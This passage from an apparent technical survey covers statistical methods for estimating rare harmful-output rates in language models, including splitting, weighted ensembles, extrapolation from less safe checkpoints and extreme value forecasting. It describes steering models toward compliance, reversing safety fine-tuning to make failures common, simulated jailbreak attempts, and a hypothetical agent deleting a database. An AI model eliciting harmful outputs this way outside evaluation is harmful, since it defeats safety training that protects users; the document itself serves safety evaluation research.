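over the chosen prompts. Suppose a cheap classifier flags 1% of a million logged prompts as risky, and the evaluator takes half of the sample from these. Flagged prompts then have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the others have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The result is unbiased for the log as a whole, provided that each μ̂(cᵢ) is unbiased, which is another reason to prefer the ordinary estimator for the individual prompts. It still measures only the harm from prompts in the log and not from new kinds of prompt.

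### Objections to relying on exact probabilities

The most obvious objection is that Angell and colleagues need the target model's weights, both to steer it and to score the outputs. Developers have these before release, and anyone can get them for an open-weight model, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually can't. Being able to score outputs without the weights would help, since the proposal could be an open model that uses the same tokens, although its harmful answers might have very different proportions from the target's. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the ability to start the target's answer and read its next-token probabilities. The access requirement limits who can use the method, but it doesn't favour SNIS, which also needs the target's scores.

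Yang and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that steering needs examples of the behaviour, and finding them can be as hard as measuring the rate. This is only partly true of the experiments on harmful requests. The steering direction came from harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect, rather than from the target's harmful answers. Choosing the settings requires some harmful answers, but the steered models produce these. For sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues needed examples of the behaviour, which they obtained by instructing the target to show it. This may not work for a behaviour that training has almost eliminated.

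Iterative Unalignment needs no examples, but someone has to write a surrogate, which is easy for a chosen word and much harder for "an answer that gives dangerous help". In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for one word and used it for related events, such as either that word or another one appearing. The error grew as the event moved away from the surrogate. They haven't tried the method with a language model as the judge. Red-teaming could supply some of the missing knowledge. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler, as long as one can compute the weights. However, nobody can build a good proposal for a harm they haven't thought of, and this limits every estimator that reweights samples.

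The third objection is that "exact" probabilities may not be those the software used. Let q be the probability in the weight and q′ the distribution that the serving engine really sampled from. The ordinary estimator then converges to

Σ q′(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x) · q′(x)/q(x)

which is μ times the average of q′/q over the target's harmful outputs. Small gaps can add up. If the engine's log-probabilities for harmful text are higher than the reported ones by 0.001 per token, the estimate for 300-token answers is too high by a factor of e^0.3, or 35%. SNIS would remove the error only if harmless outputs had the same total gap.

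Switching back to the target model early reduces the problem. If the serving engine generates everything after the first 20 tokens, those later tokens are true samples from the deployed model, so their probabilities aren't needed. The same gap of 0.001 per token then causes an error of only 2%.

An evaluator can also test the software by setting the steering strength to zero. The proposal and target are then the same distribution, so every weight should be exactly 1. If the generating engine reports q and a separate program computes p, any spread in the weights shows how much the two disagree. This test can't detect an engine that samples from one distribution and reports probabilities from another, so the evaluator should also check that token frequencies match the reported probabilities on a few short prompts. An error of 35% hardly matters when deciding whether a rate is nearer to 10⁻⁵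 or 10⁻⁶, but it would make a comparison between two similar models meaningless.

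## The case for methods without density ratios

Importance sampling weights each sample by a density ratio. These weights can be very uneven or slightly wrong, and a closed interface may not provide the probabilities needed to compute them. Some methods therefore avoid density ratios. One kind samples from the target distribution and approaches the rare event in stages, and another measures harm where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare.

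### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger ones. It needs a graded score S(x), with harm defined as S(x) ≥ γ, and a series of rising thresholds γ₁, …, γ_m that ends at γ. An output that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

μ = P(S ≥ γ₁) × P(S ≥ γ₂ | S ≥ γ₁) × … × P(S ≥ γ_m | S ≥ γ_{m−1})

If one in ten outputs reaches the first of six thresholds, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, then μ = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. An estimate of a probability of 0.1 from N independent draws has a relative variance of 9/N, so the product of six such estimates has a relative variance of about 54/N. A relative standard error of 10% then requires 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 10⁸ for direct sampling.

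Subset simulation, a version of splitting from structural engineering, chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N outputs from the target and score them.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the top tenth of the outputs reach.
3. Start a Markov chain from each output in that top tenth, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, until there are N outputs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the outputs reach γ. The estimate is the harmful fraction of the last sample, multiplied by 0.1 for every threshold passed on the way.

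For text, the chain can delete the end of an output and sample a new ending from the target, as in transition path sampling. The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio, so if all outputs have the same length, the chain accepts every new output that reaches the threshold. Successive outputs in a chain resemble each other, so the method needs more samples than independent draws would for the same precision. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 samples per level. At that size, estimating a rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 10⁵ samples, compared with 10⁷ for direct sampling. Setting each threshold from the samples also biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples per level.

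The main difficulty is finding a suitable score, because yes-or-no verdicts are too coarse to set the thresholds, as with the multi-level cross-entropy method. A substitute score can cause a bias that larger samples don't remove. For example, if the score counts alarming words and 40% of the harmful answers contain hardly any, the first threshold discards those answers and the final estimate is 40% too low.

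Wang and colleagues learn the score from examples and then correct for its mistakes. They take the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, for labelled harmful and harmless conversations, and score new ones by how close they come to the harmful group. If B is the event that this score passes the final threshold, then

harmful-output rate = P(B) × precision/recall

where precision is the harmful share of B and recall is the share of all harmful cases that fall in B. With P(B) = 2 × 10⁻⁵, a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6, the rate is 10⁻⁵.

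The correction was tested on simulated populations of users in which a small fraction attempt jailbreaks. When that fraction was at least one in 1,000, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The correction was refitted on new labelled data for a different style of attack. Recall is the hard part to measure because it requires a representative sample of harmful cases, including those that the score misses. When only one output in a million is harmful, ordinary sampling finds too few cases to measure recall, just as it finds too few to estimate the rate directly.

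### Weighted ensemble sampling

Splitting can also happen during generation. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo does this with learned twist functions and importance weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a simpler method from molecular simulation. In the adapted method, the original model generates every token.

The method maintains N unfinished outputs, called walkers, each of which carries a share of the total probability. At the start every walker is an empty text with a mass of 1/N. The method then repeats four steps:

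1. Let the original model extend each walker to the next checkpoint, for example by five tokens. The masses stay the same.
2. Sort the walkers into groups that should differ in how likely they are to end in harm, and add up the mass of each group.
3. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's walkers with probabilities proportional to their masses, so that some walkers get several copies and others disappear.
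4. Divide the group's mass equally among its new walkers.

When the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total mass of the harmful ones.

The example model opens with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001 and gives a harmful answer in a fifth of those cases, so μ = 0.0002. Of 10,000 walkers, about ten comply, with a total mass of 0.001. If the groups are "complies" and "refuses", each gets 5,000 walkers, so each compliant walker has a mass of 0.001/5,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. When the model finishes the answers, about 1,000 of the compliant ones are harmful, with a total mass of 1,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0002.

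To see why the grouping can't bias the estimate, let ψ be the probability that the original model will end in harm if it continues from a given prefix. Multiply each walker's mass by its ψ and call the sum over all walkers M. At the start M equals μ. At the end ψ is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, so M is the estimate. Extending the texts doesn't change M on average, because the ψ of a prefix is the average ψ of its possible continuations. Now consider a group with mass W and n places. Each place has a mass of W/n and goes to walker i with probability wᵢ/W, where wᵢ is that walker's mass, so the group's expected contribution after the draw is

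n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) ψᵢ = Σ wᵢψᵢ

This equals its contribution before the draw for any groups and any number of places, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one place.

The grouping does affect the variance. Each redistribution adds W²V/n for every group, where V is the variance of ψ within the group, so a good group contains prefixes with similar chances of ending in harm. A poor grouping can make the method less efficient than direct sampling. If nine of ten groups have almost no mass and no connection with harm, they still take nine-tenths of the walkers. The remaining N/10 walkers must represent nearly the whole distribution, so the method needs about ten times as many samples as direct sampling.

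Liu and colleagues observed such losses with TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, on a prompt for which toxic continuations had a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples. Grouping walkers at random was 0.18 times as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of those runs gave an estimate of zero. Grouping them by a toxicity classifier's score for the unfinished text was 0.38 times as efficient, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to its ending. The better versions grouped walkers by the model's internal representations at first and switched to the classifier later, and were between 1.01 and 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Even the best had a typical error of about 160% of the true rate in a single run.

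The compliant-opening example suggests one reason the gains can be small. All 5,000 compliant walkers descend from about ten, and chance variation in that number alone causes a relative error of 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 101,000 walkers, compared with 500,000 direct samples and 900 samples from the steered proposal. The method can copy a compliant opening only after the original model has produced one. If the opening had a probability of 10⁻⁶, 99% of runs with 10,000 walkers would give an estimate of zero. The method is therefore better suited to harms that develop through several moderately unlikely steps than to harms that depend on one very unlikely opening.

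A finished run can also be reused for other definitions of harm. If a developer adds a category later, the judge can rescore the stored outputs, and the new estimate is still unbiased. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the perfect proposal for the old definition, which never produces outputs in the new category. A defensive mixture of whole outputs also avoids that problem, though with either method the stored sample may contain too few outputs in the new category for a precise estimate.

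Grouping by internal representations requires access to the model's internals. Someone without that access could group by a classifier's score or by text embeddings from a separate model, but would still need an interface that continues unfinished answers.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to activations, which, unlike text, can change gradually. The task, which comes from Wu and Hilton, is to estimate how often a chosen token is the model's most probable next token after a random prompt.

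Wu and Hilton had already tried to extrapolate from activations. One of their methods splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines parts from different activations as if they were independent, which turns n activations into n² artificial ones. The parts are uncorrelated but can depend on each other, and the method tends to overestimate the rates of the rarest tokens.

The splitting method instead fits a probability distribution to the recorded activations. An activation's margin is the model's score for the chosen token minus its highest score for any other token, so the event occurs when the margin is positive. At each level, the method discards the activations with low margins, copies the others and moves the copies with a Markov chain. The chain follows the gradient of the fitted density and rejects any move that takes the margin below the current threshold. The estimate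 is the product of the fractions that survive each level.

This estimate is for the fitted distribution and can be badly wrong if the fit is poor in the tail. A value more than five standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under a normal distribution. Under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is about 400 times higher. A few thousand recorded activations would contain hardly any values that far out, so they provide little evidence about which distribution is right. Running the splitting algorithm for longer doesn't correct a poor fit.

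The method uses Student-t distributions, which worked considerably better than normal distributions in tuning, but it treats the transformed coordinates as independent. The paper attributes its worst underestimates, most visibly for random hexadecimal prompts, to the fitted tail rather than to slow mixing of the chain. The chain may also reach activations that no real prompt produces. All the tests used models with one to four layers and a single output token. A harmful answer depends on a long series of activations, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in that case.

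### Using only prompts and responses

RARETRAP, by Eshra and colleagues, applies subset simulation to closed models. It estimates how often a random prompt causes an extreme response, and it needs only the text of prompts and responses. Since the distribution of real prompts is unknown, the method constructs its own. It draws 200 independent standard normal numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model. The tokens whose embeddings are nearest to those points form the prompt. The Markov chain makes small changes to the 200 numbers, whose density is known exactly, and the target model only has to answer the resulting prompts.

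For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The first 1,000 prompts gave a threshold of 878 tokens, and the next two levels raised it to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last sample, about 335 of 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct samples would contain about one such response.

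Response length works well as a score because it is graded and easy to measure. Repetition, the only other behaviour tested, is also graded. Harmful content would need a similarly graded score.

The estimate also depends heavily on the constructed prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated rate of over-long responses was 54.5% with prompts built from the model's own embeddings and 0.93% with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Across all the tests, estimates varied by up to two orders of magnitude depending on the surrogate, the model that supplied the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The probabilities are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate of over-long responses among ten open models ranged from 0.13% to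 100%.

In four configurations, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

### Extrapolating from less safe models

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as an earlier checkpoint, that produces harmful outputs more often. Logit-path extrapolation mixes the token scores of the two versions to create a series of models between them. It measures the harm rate in the models where harm is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the target model.

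Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get both the rate and the slope of the line from a single point. Let p_M be a base model and p_N a version fine-tuned for safety. For each token v, define d(v) = log p_M(v) − log p_N(v), with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. The path is

log p_α(v) = log p_M(v) + α d(v) − log Z_α

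where Z_α is a sum over the vocabulary. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the base model, which reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and usually makes failures common.

The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(x) over all failing outputs. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d log P(α)/dα = the average of d log p_α(x)/dα over failing outputs

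For a single output, the derivative is the sum over its tokens of d(v) minus the average of d under p_α at that step. The software already has these numbers from generating the text. The estimate at another point β is then

P̂(β) = P̂(α) exp((β − α)s)

where P̂(α) is the measured failure rate and s is the average derivative.

In the main example, the model writes code to compare two secret tokens, and an output fails if the code could leak information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed. Estimating the fine-tuned model's rate means extending the line by 5.5 units. A slope of 1.5 would give an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a slope of 1.6 would give 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate considerably.

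The measurement has to come from a point where failures are common but the line has not yet started to flatten. Reichherzer and colleagues find this point without judging any outputs, by estimating the KL divergence from the base model at many points along the path. This divergence rises as failures become more common and levels off when nearly all outputs fail, so its shape suggests where the log failure rate is still rising steadily. The scan saves labels but requires many samples. For 14 short coding cases, they judged about 14,300 of the 50,200 outputs they generated.

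The 41 targets all came from versions of Qwen3-8B writing code. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The largest errors were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

They also reweighted each batch by importance sampling, which doesn't assume a straight line but does require the batch to contain the target's kinds of failure. For one target with a failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, none of its recorded failures appeared among the amplified ones. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.3% of the true rate, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. Extrapolation may have been partly lucky here. If the reweighted estimate is right for the failures in the batch, the line overestimated their rate by a factor of about 100, and its total was close because other failures happened to make up the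 difference. The total rate may well fall more steadily than the rate of any one kind of failure, because other kinds replace those that become rarer, but this isn't guaranteed.

Extrapolation can also miss harm that doesn't grow along the path. Suppose one kind of harmful answer has a rate of 10⁻⁶ in the target and becomes ten times as common with each step away from it, while another kind stays at 4 × 10⁻⁶. After five steps, the growing kind has a rate of 10%, and a batch of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain none of the other kind. Extrapolating back to the target gives 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true total, and reweighting the batch gives the same wrong answer.

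This approach also does not solve the access problem. Mixing the two models requires a shared vocabulary and both models' next-token probabilities at every step, and an analyst with that access could also use ordinary importance sampling.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, extrapolates over prompts instead of models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how high the harmful-output rate of the worst prompt will be among n prompts in deployment, given the rates of a much smaller evaluation set. They convert each prompt's rate μ into a score

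ψ = −log(−log μ)

which rises with μ and can take any value. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. This holds if the maximum of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three possible limits for maxima. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The worst of n prompts should be near the level exceeded by a share 1/n, which gives

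ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate μ of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻³. Then −log μ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is −log μ = 5.18, or μ = 0.6%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is μ = 2.1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated exactly from token probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a normal distribution to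 all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

They did better at forecasting the share of prompts whose rate for a key word exceeds a threshold, even when too few prompts in the evaluation set exceeded it to measure that share directly. In those cases, the error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six.

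The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy. A model's loss falls predictably as training continues, and Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more prompts is like taking more optimisation steps. The ten highest scores may also come from an unrepresentative part of the tail. If one user in 100,000 has a jailbreak that nearly always works, an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no sign of it. The forecast would then miss it even if users' behaviour never changed. The tests also did not cover changes in behaviour.

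This method also needs a harmful-output rate for every prompt it fits, so it can't replace the other estimators. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked for a key word anywhere in each answer. That is too few answers to measure rates far below one in 500. They suggest using importance sampling to estimate the rates with less compute. Angell and colleagues combine importance-sampled rates with extreme value theory in their worst-case forecasts.

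### What replaces the constant

Each method avoids the target's normalising constant but has other requirements. The table lists the access each method needs and what must be true of the rare outputs or prompts.

| Method | Access needed | Condition on the tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subset simulation on text | Continuing unfinished outputs | A graded score that all harmful outputs pass at every level |
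| Weighted ensemble | Continuing unfinished outputs | None for unbiasedness; informative groups for precision |
| Splitting in activation space | Activations | The fitted distribution is right where there are few data |
| RARETRAP | Prompts and responses | A graded measure of severity |
| Extrapolation between models | Next-token probabilities of both models | The log failure rate stays on a straight line |
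| Extreme-value forecasting | A harm rate for each evaluation prompt | A Gumbel tail, and the same prompt distribution in deployment |

Weighted ensemble sampling makes the weakest assumption and works for some targets whose normalising constant is unknown. For the system that redraws until a filter passes the output, one run on the original model gives the mass of harmful outputs that pass and the mass of all outputs that pass. Their ratio is the harmful-output rate. The power distribution is harder because nobody can sample from it exactly. The analyst would have to run the method on the original model, multiply each final mass by p₀(x)^(α−1) and divide by the total, which again requires density ratios and self-normalisation. Avoiding density ratios is therefore mainly useful when the target is easy to sample but its probabilities are unavailable, as with many closed models.

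Larger samples reduce the error of some of these methods but not others. A weighted ensemble with poor groups still converges to the true rate, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. If the trend bends beyond the measured range, or a fitted tail is too thin, no number of samples will remove the resulting error. Developers can test for such errors on prompts with rates near 10⁻³, where direct sampling is practical. A method that fails there is unlikely to work at 10⁻⁷, but success is only moderate evidence that it will, because the trend could change over the four orders of magnitude in between.

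## How weights behave over long outputs

Many of the calculations so far assumed that every harmful output has about the same weight. That is plausible for ten tokens but much harder to achieve for a thousand, because the weight of an output is a product with one factor per token:

w(x) = p(t₁)/q(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁)/q(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)/q(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of the weight is a sum of n terms, one for each generated token, so small differences between the two models add up and the spread of the weights grows with output length. As Yang and colleagues point out, a longer prompt adds no terms to the sum.

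Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work through an example that is easy to adapt to text. Suppose each of 100 words is independently red or blue, and the probability of red is 0.7 under the target and 0.5 under the proposal. Each red multiplies the weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each blue multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A typical text from the proposal has 50 reds and a weight of about 0.00016, while a typical text from the target has 70 reds and a weight of about 3,700. The weights still average one under the proposal, but more than half of that average comes from texts with at least 70 reds, which the proposal produces about once in 25,000 samples.

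### How many samples a long output needs

The general result of Chatterjee and Diaconis is that the number of samples must be about

N ≈ exp(KL(p, q)), where KL(p, q) = E_p[log w(x)]

This is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, measured in nats (natural-log units). A typical output of the target has a log weight near KL(p, q), so the proposal produces such outputs about exp(KL(p, q)) times less often than the target does. With far fewer than exp(KL(p, q)) draws, the sample will probably contain none of them. In the red-and-blue example, the divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives a sample size of about 3,700.

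If the two models differ by a constant amount per token, the divergence is proportional to the output's length, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.

| Divergence per token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 nats | 1 nat, 3 samples | 5 nats, 150 samples |
| 0.01 nats | 2 nats, 7 samples | 10 nats, 22,000 samples |
| 0.05 nats | 10 nats, 22,000 samples | 50 nats, 5 × 10²¹ samples |

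These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates and don't guarantee any particular accuracy. Under the theorem, somewhat more than exp(KL + s) samples are enough and somewhat fewer than exp(KL − s) are too few, where s is the typical fluctuation of the log weight under the target. If the log weights are roughly normal, s is √(2 KL), or 4.5 at 10 nats, so the figure of 22,000 samples could be off by a factor of about 90 in either direction. At 50 nats the factor is about 22,000, but even a reduction that large would leave far too many samples to draw.

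The same threshold applies to SNIS, but the failure is harder to notice. For example, SNIS with 500 draws could be used to estimate how often the target writes at most 67 reds. The true share is about 29%. The proposal exceeds 67 reds only about once in 5,000 texts, so about 90% of 500-draw samples contain no such text, and the estimate is then exactly 100%. With too few draws, the ordinary estimator usually gives a total weight well below one, which is a visible sign of error, but SNIS removes that sign by dividing by the total.

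An older line of work measures the difficulty by κ, the average squared weight when the weights average one. In *Importance Sampling*, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove the earlier bound of 4κ/N on the mean squared error of SNIS and a bound of 12κ/N on its bias, and show that κ is at least exp(KL). When the tokens are independent, κ is the product of its per-token values, so it also grows exponentially with length. In the red-and-blue example, κ is 1.16 per word and 1.16¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 million for the text, compared with 3,700 for exp(KL).

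The two measures differ this much because κ reflects the mean squared error and exp(KL) reflects the typical absolute error. A few extremely rare and extremely large weights can dominate the mean squared error even when most estimates are close to the truth. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when κ is infinite, the mean squared error is infinite too, but the typical absolute error may still be moderate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds that accuracy changes sharply depending on whether N grows faster or slower than κ, but its result concerns accuracy across a whole class of functions. For estimating one harmful-output rate to the right order of magnitude, exp(KL) is the better guide.

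An identity from Yang and colleagues shows how the second moment builds up when the tokens aren't independent. With exact probabilities,

κ − 1 = E_q[Σ W²ₜ₋₁ χ²ₜ], summed over the tokens t

where Wₜ₋₁ is the weight of the text before token t and χ²ₜ is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. A given discrepancy at token 200 therefore matters a million times more in a text whose weight so far is 1,000 than in one whose weight is 1.

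### What a harm indicator requires

For the probability of a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target by p_A, the target restricted to the harmful outputs. Ordinary importance sampling needs about exp(KL(p_A, q)) samples, so it doesn't matter how badly the proposal imitates harmless text. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, split this divergence into two parts:

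KL(p_A, q) = log(1/α) + KL(p_A, q_A)

Here α is the proposal's probability of harm and q_A is the proposal restricted to harmful outputs. The number of samples needed is therefore about 1/α times the exponential of the distortion within the harmful outputs. If the proposal is the target, the distortion is zero and the formula gives 1/μ, which matches direct sampling.

At μ = 10⁻⁶, direct sampling corresponds to a divergence of log(10⁶) = 13.8 nats, so a proposal with a larger divergence is worse than direct sampling. The break-even divergence is 0.069 nats per token for a 200-token output and 0.014 for a 1,000-token output. An unsafe model that differs from the target's harmful answers by 0.05 nats per token is therefore better than direct sampling at 200 tokens but far worse at 1,000, where it would need 5 × 10²¹ samples and direct sampling would need a few million.

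SNIS also requires KL(p, q) to be small, which is often the harder condition to meet because an unsafe model may almost never refuse. If the target refuses 99% of the time and the unsafe model refuses with probability 10⁻⁸, this difference alone makes KL(p, q) at least 18 nats, and it takes about 10⁸ draws to see the first refusal. By contrast, if half of the unsafe model's outputs are harmful, with a distortion of 2 nats, estimating the numerator takes only some small multiple of 2 × e² ≈ 15 draws. Output length isn't the cause here, since refusals are short. When the target's usual answer is long and harmless, per-token differences add to KL(p, q).

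### Length is not always the problem

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which the weight is a long product of ratios but importance sampling still needs relatively few samples. The target is a random path across an n × n grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right, with every path equally likely. The proposal chooses each step by a coin toss until the path hits the far edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. The weight depends only on when the path hits the edge, and the number of samples needed grows like √n. For n = 1,000 the path has 2,000 steps, yet exp(KL) is about 14. Agapiou and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a high dimension raises the number of samples needed much more when every coordinate keeps contributing than when the later ones hardly matter.

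The experiments with trained proposals fit this picture, though they stop at 50 tokens. In the GPT-2 Small tests, Yang and colleagues needed about 349 samples for 10-token outputs, 255 for 30 tokens and 1,100 for 50, so the number did not grow exponentially with length. Inserting one unusual word requires a large change at one position, and the proposal can stay close to the target elsewhere. However, a harmful answer of 500 tokens may well require changes throughout.

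So the practical question is how to keep the total divergence down to a few nats. There are three main ways of doing it.

#### Switching back to the target

When the steered model writes only the first k tokens, as in the method of Angell and colleagues, the remaining factors all equal one. The divergence becomes

KL(p_A, q) = KL over the first k tokens + E_p_A[log(1/ψ)]

where ψ is the probability that the target, left to continue from the first k tokens, ends in harm. In the earlier example, the steered model complies half of the time and a fifth of the compliant answers are harmful. The two terms are log 2 and log 5, which add up to log 10, so about one draw in ten is useful. The length of the answer doesn't appear anywhere.

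Switching to the target early can lower ψ. An agent might work normally for 2,000 tokens and then delete a database. Steering its first 20 tokens may not make the deletion any more likely, in which case ψ ≈ μ and the method gains nothing. One could instead steer a short window around the dangerous decision, since tokens drawn from the target leave the weight unchanged, but this requires knowing where the window is. Early switching suits cases where the opening determines whether the output is harmful, which probably include many failures of safety-trained chat models.

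#### Mixing whole outputs or single tokens

In a defensive mixture with equal shares of the target and an unsafe model u, q(x) ≥ ½p(x) and q(x) ≥ ½u(x). The weight limit of 2 means that KL(p, q) is at most log 2 = 0.7 nats for outputs of any length, which solves the denominator problem of SNIS completely. For the numerator, the two inequalities give

exp(KL(p_A, q)) ≤ 2 × the smaller of exp(KL(p_A, u)) and 1/μ

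If the unsafe model is 50 nats away from the target's harmful answers, the mixture needs up to about 2/μ samples, because it is in effect direct sampling with half of the draws wasted. That is far fewer than 5 × 10²¹, but a weight limit of 2 doesn't show that the estimator is efficient.

Mixing the two models half and half at every token gives a much weaker limit on the weight, 2ⁿ for an output of n tokens. An output reaches this limit only if the unsafe model assigns zero probability to every one of its tokens, but even 30 such tokens contribute a factor of 2³⁰ ≈ 10⁹.

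The token-level mixture can still be the better choice for estimating the numerator. Once an answer is clearly harmful, conditioning on harm barely changes how the target continues it. If the unsafe model differs from the target only slightly at each token, mixing the two equally reduces the KL divergence to about a quarter, because the divergence grows with the square of a small difference. At 0.05 nats per token and 500 tokens, the unsafe model alone has a divergence of 25 nats. Token-level mixing reduces that to about 6 nats, which corresponds to roughly 500 samples. Each opening token at which the unsafe model makes compliance more likely adds at most 0.7 nats. The mixture of whole outputs would still need up to two million samples at μ = 10⁻⁶. Because the token-level mixture has the weaker guarantee, an analyst who needs SNIS could use a mixture of whole outputs in which one component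 is itself a token-level mixture.

#### Resampling during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo evens out the weights every few tokens, before the token ratios can compound over the whole output. A weighted ensemble draws every token from the target, so it has no token ratios to accumulate.

Liu and colleagues derive the variance of their weighted ensemble for large samples, and it is a sum over the checkpoints:

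N × variance → Σ (π²/a)(U + V), summed over checkpoints and groups

For each group of partial outputs, π is the group's probability under the target and a is its share of the walkers. U is the variance that the next stretch of text adds to the chance of harm, and V is the variance of that chance within the group. Adding terms is much better than multiplying them, but the formula assumes that each group's share of the walkers stays fixed as the number of walkers grows.

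With a finite number of particles, resampling replaces uneven weights with dependent samples. After many rounds, most of the surviving outputs may descend from the same few openings. Yang and colleagues saw this when they tested a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that used short look-ahead continuations to compute the scores. On ten word events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the particles had collapsed onto a few high-scoring openings. They didn't train the twist functions, so the result is only weak evidence about how a well-trained version would perform. It does suggest that a good forecast of harm is at least as important for resampling as a good proposal is for importance sampling.

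### Checking the weights

An analyst can't compute KL(p, q) without knowing a good deal about the target's outputs, so in practice they rely on the weights in the sample. The usual check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Agapiou and colleagues show that it approaches N/κ in large samples, but in small ones it can make the proposal look better than it is. For 10,000 red-and-blue texts, N/κ is 0.004, but the effective sample size is never less than 1, and it will usually be higher because the texts with the largest weights are missing from the sample.

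The estimated standard error has the same weakness. In the red-and-blue example, Chatterjee and Diaconis found that it stayed fairly small at all sample sizes up to a million and understated the actual error. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, their variance is too. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a stopping rule based on this variance will, with high probability, declare success by a sample size that depends on the chosen tolerance but not on the problem. For a tolerance of 0.1, their bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³, so this objection to the rule is theoretical.

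"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" recommends trusting an estimate only if the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. This check doesn't require the normalising constants. In the red-and-blue example, it correctly showed that small samples had not converged. The paper also applies it to Donald Knuth's method for counting paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves. The share was above 20% with 1,000 draws and became small at around 10,000.

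Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, study the shape of the tail instead. They take the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Its shape parameter k indicates how heavy the tail is:

- Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the usual error estimates hold.
- Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates are still usable after smoothing, which replaces the M largest weights by the values that the fitted distribution predicts for them.
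- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical and the error estimates are unreliable.
- At 1 or more, even the mean doesn't exist.

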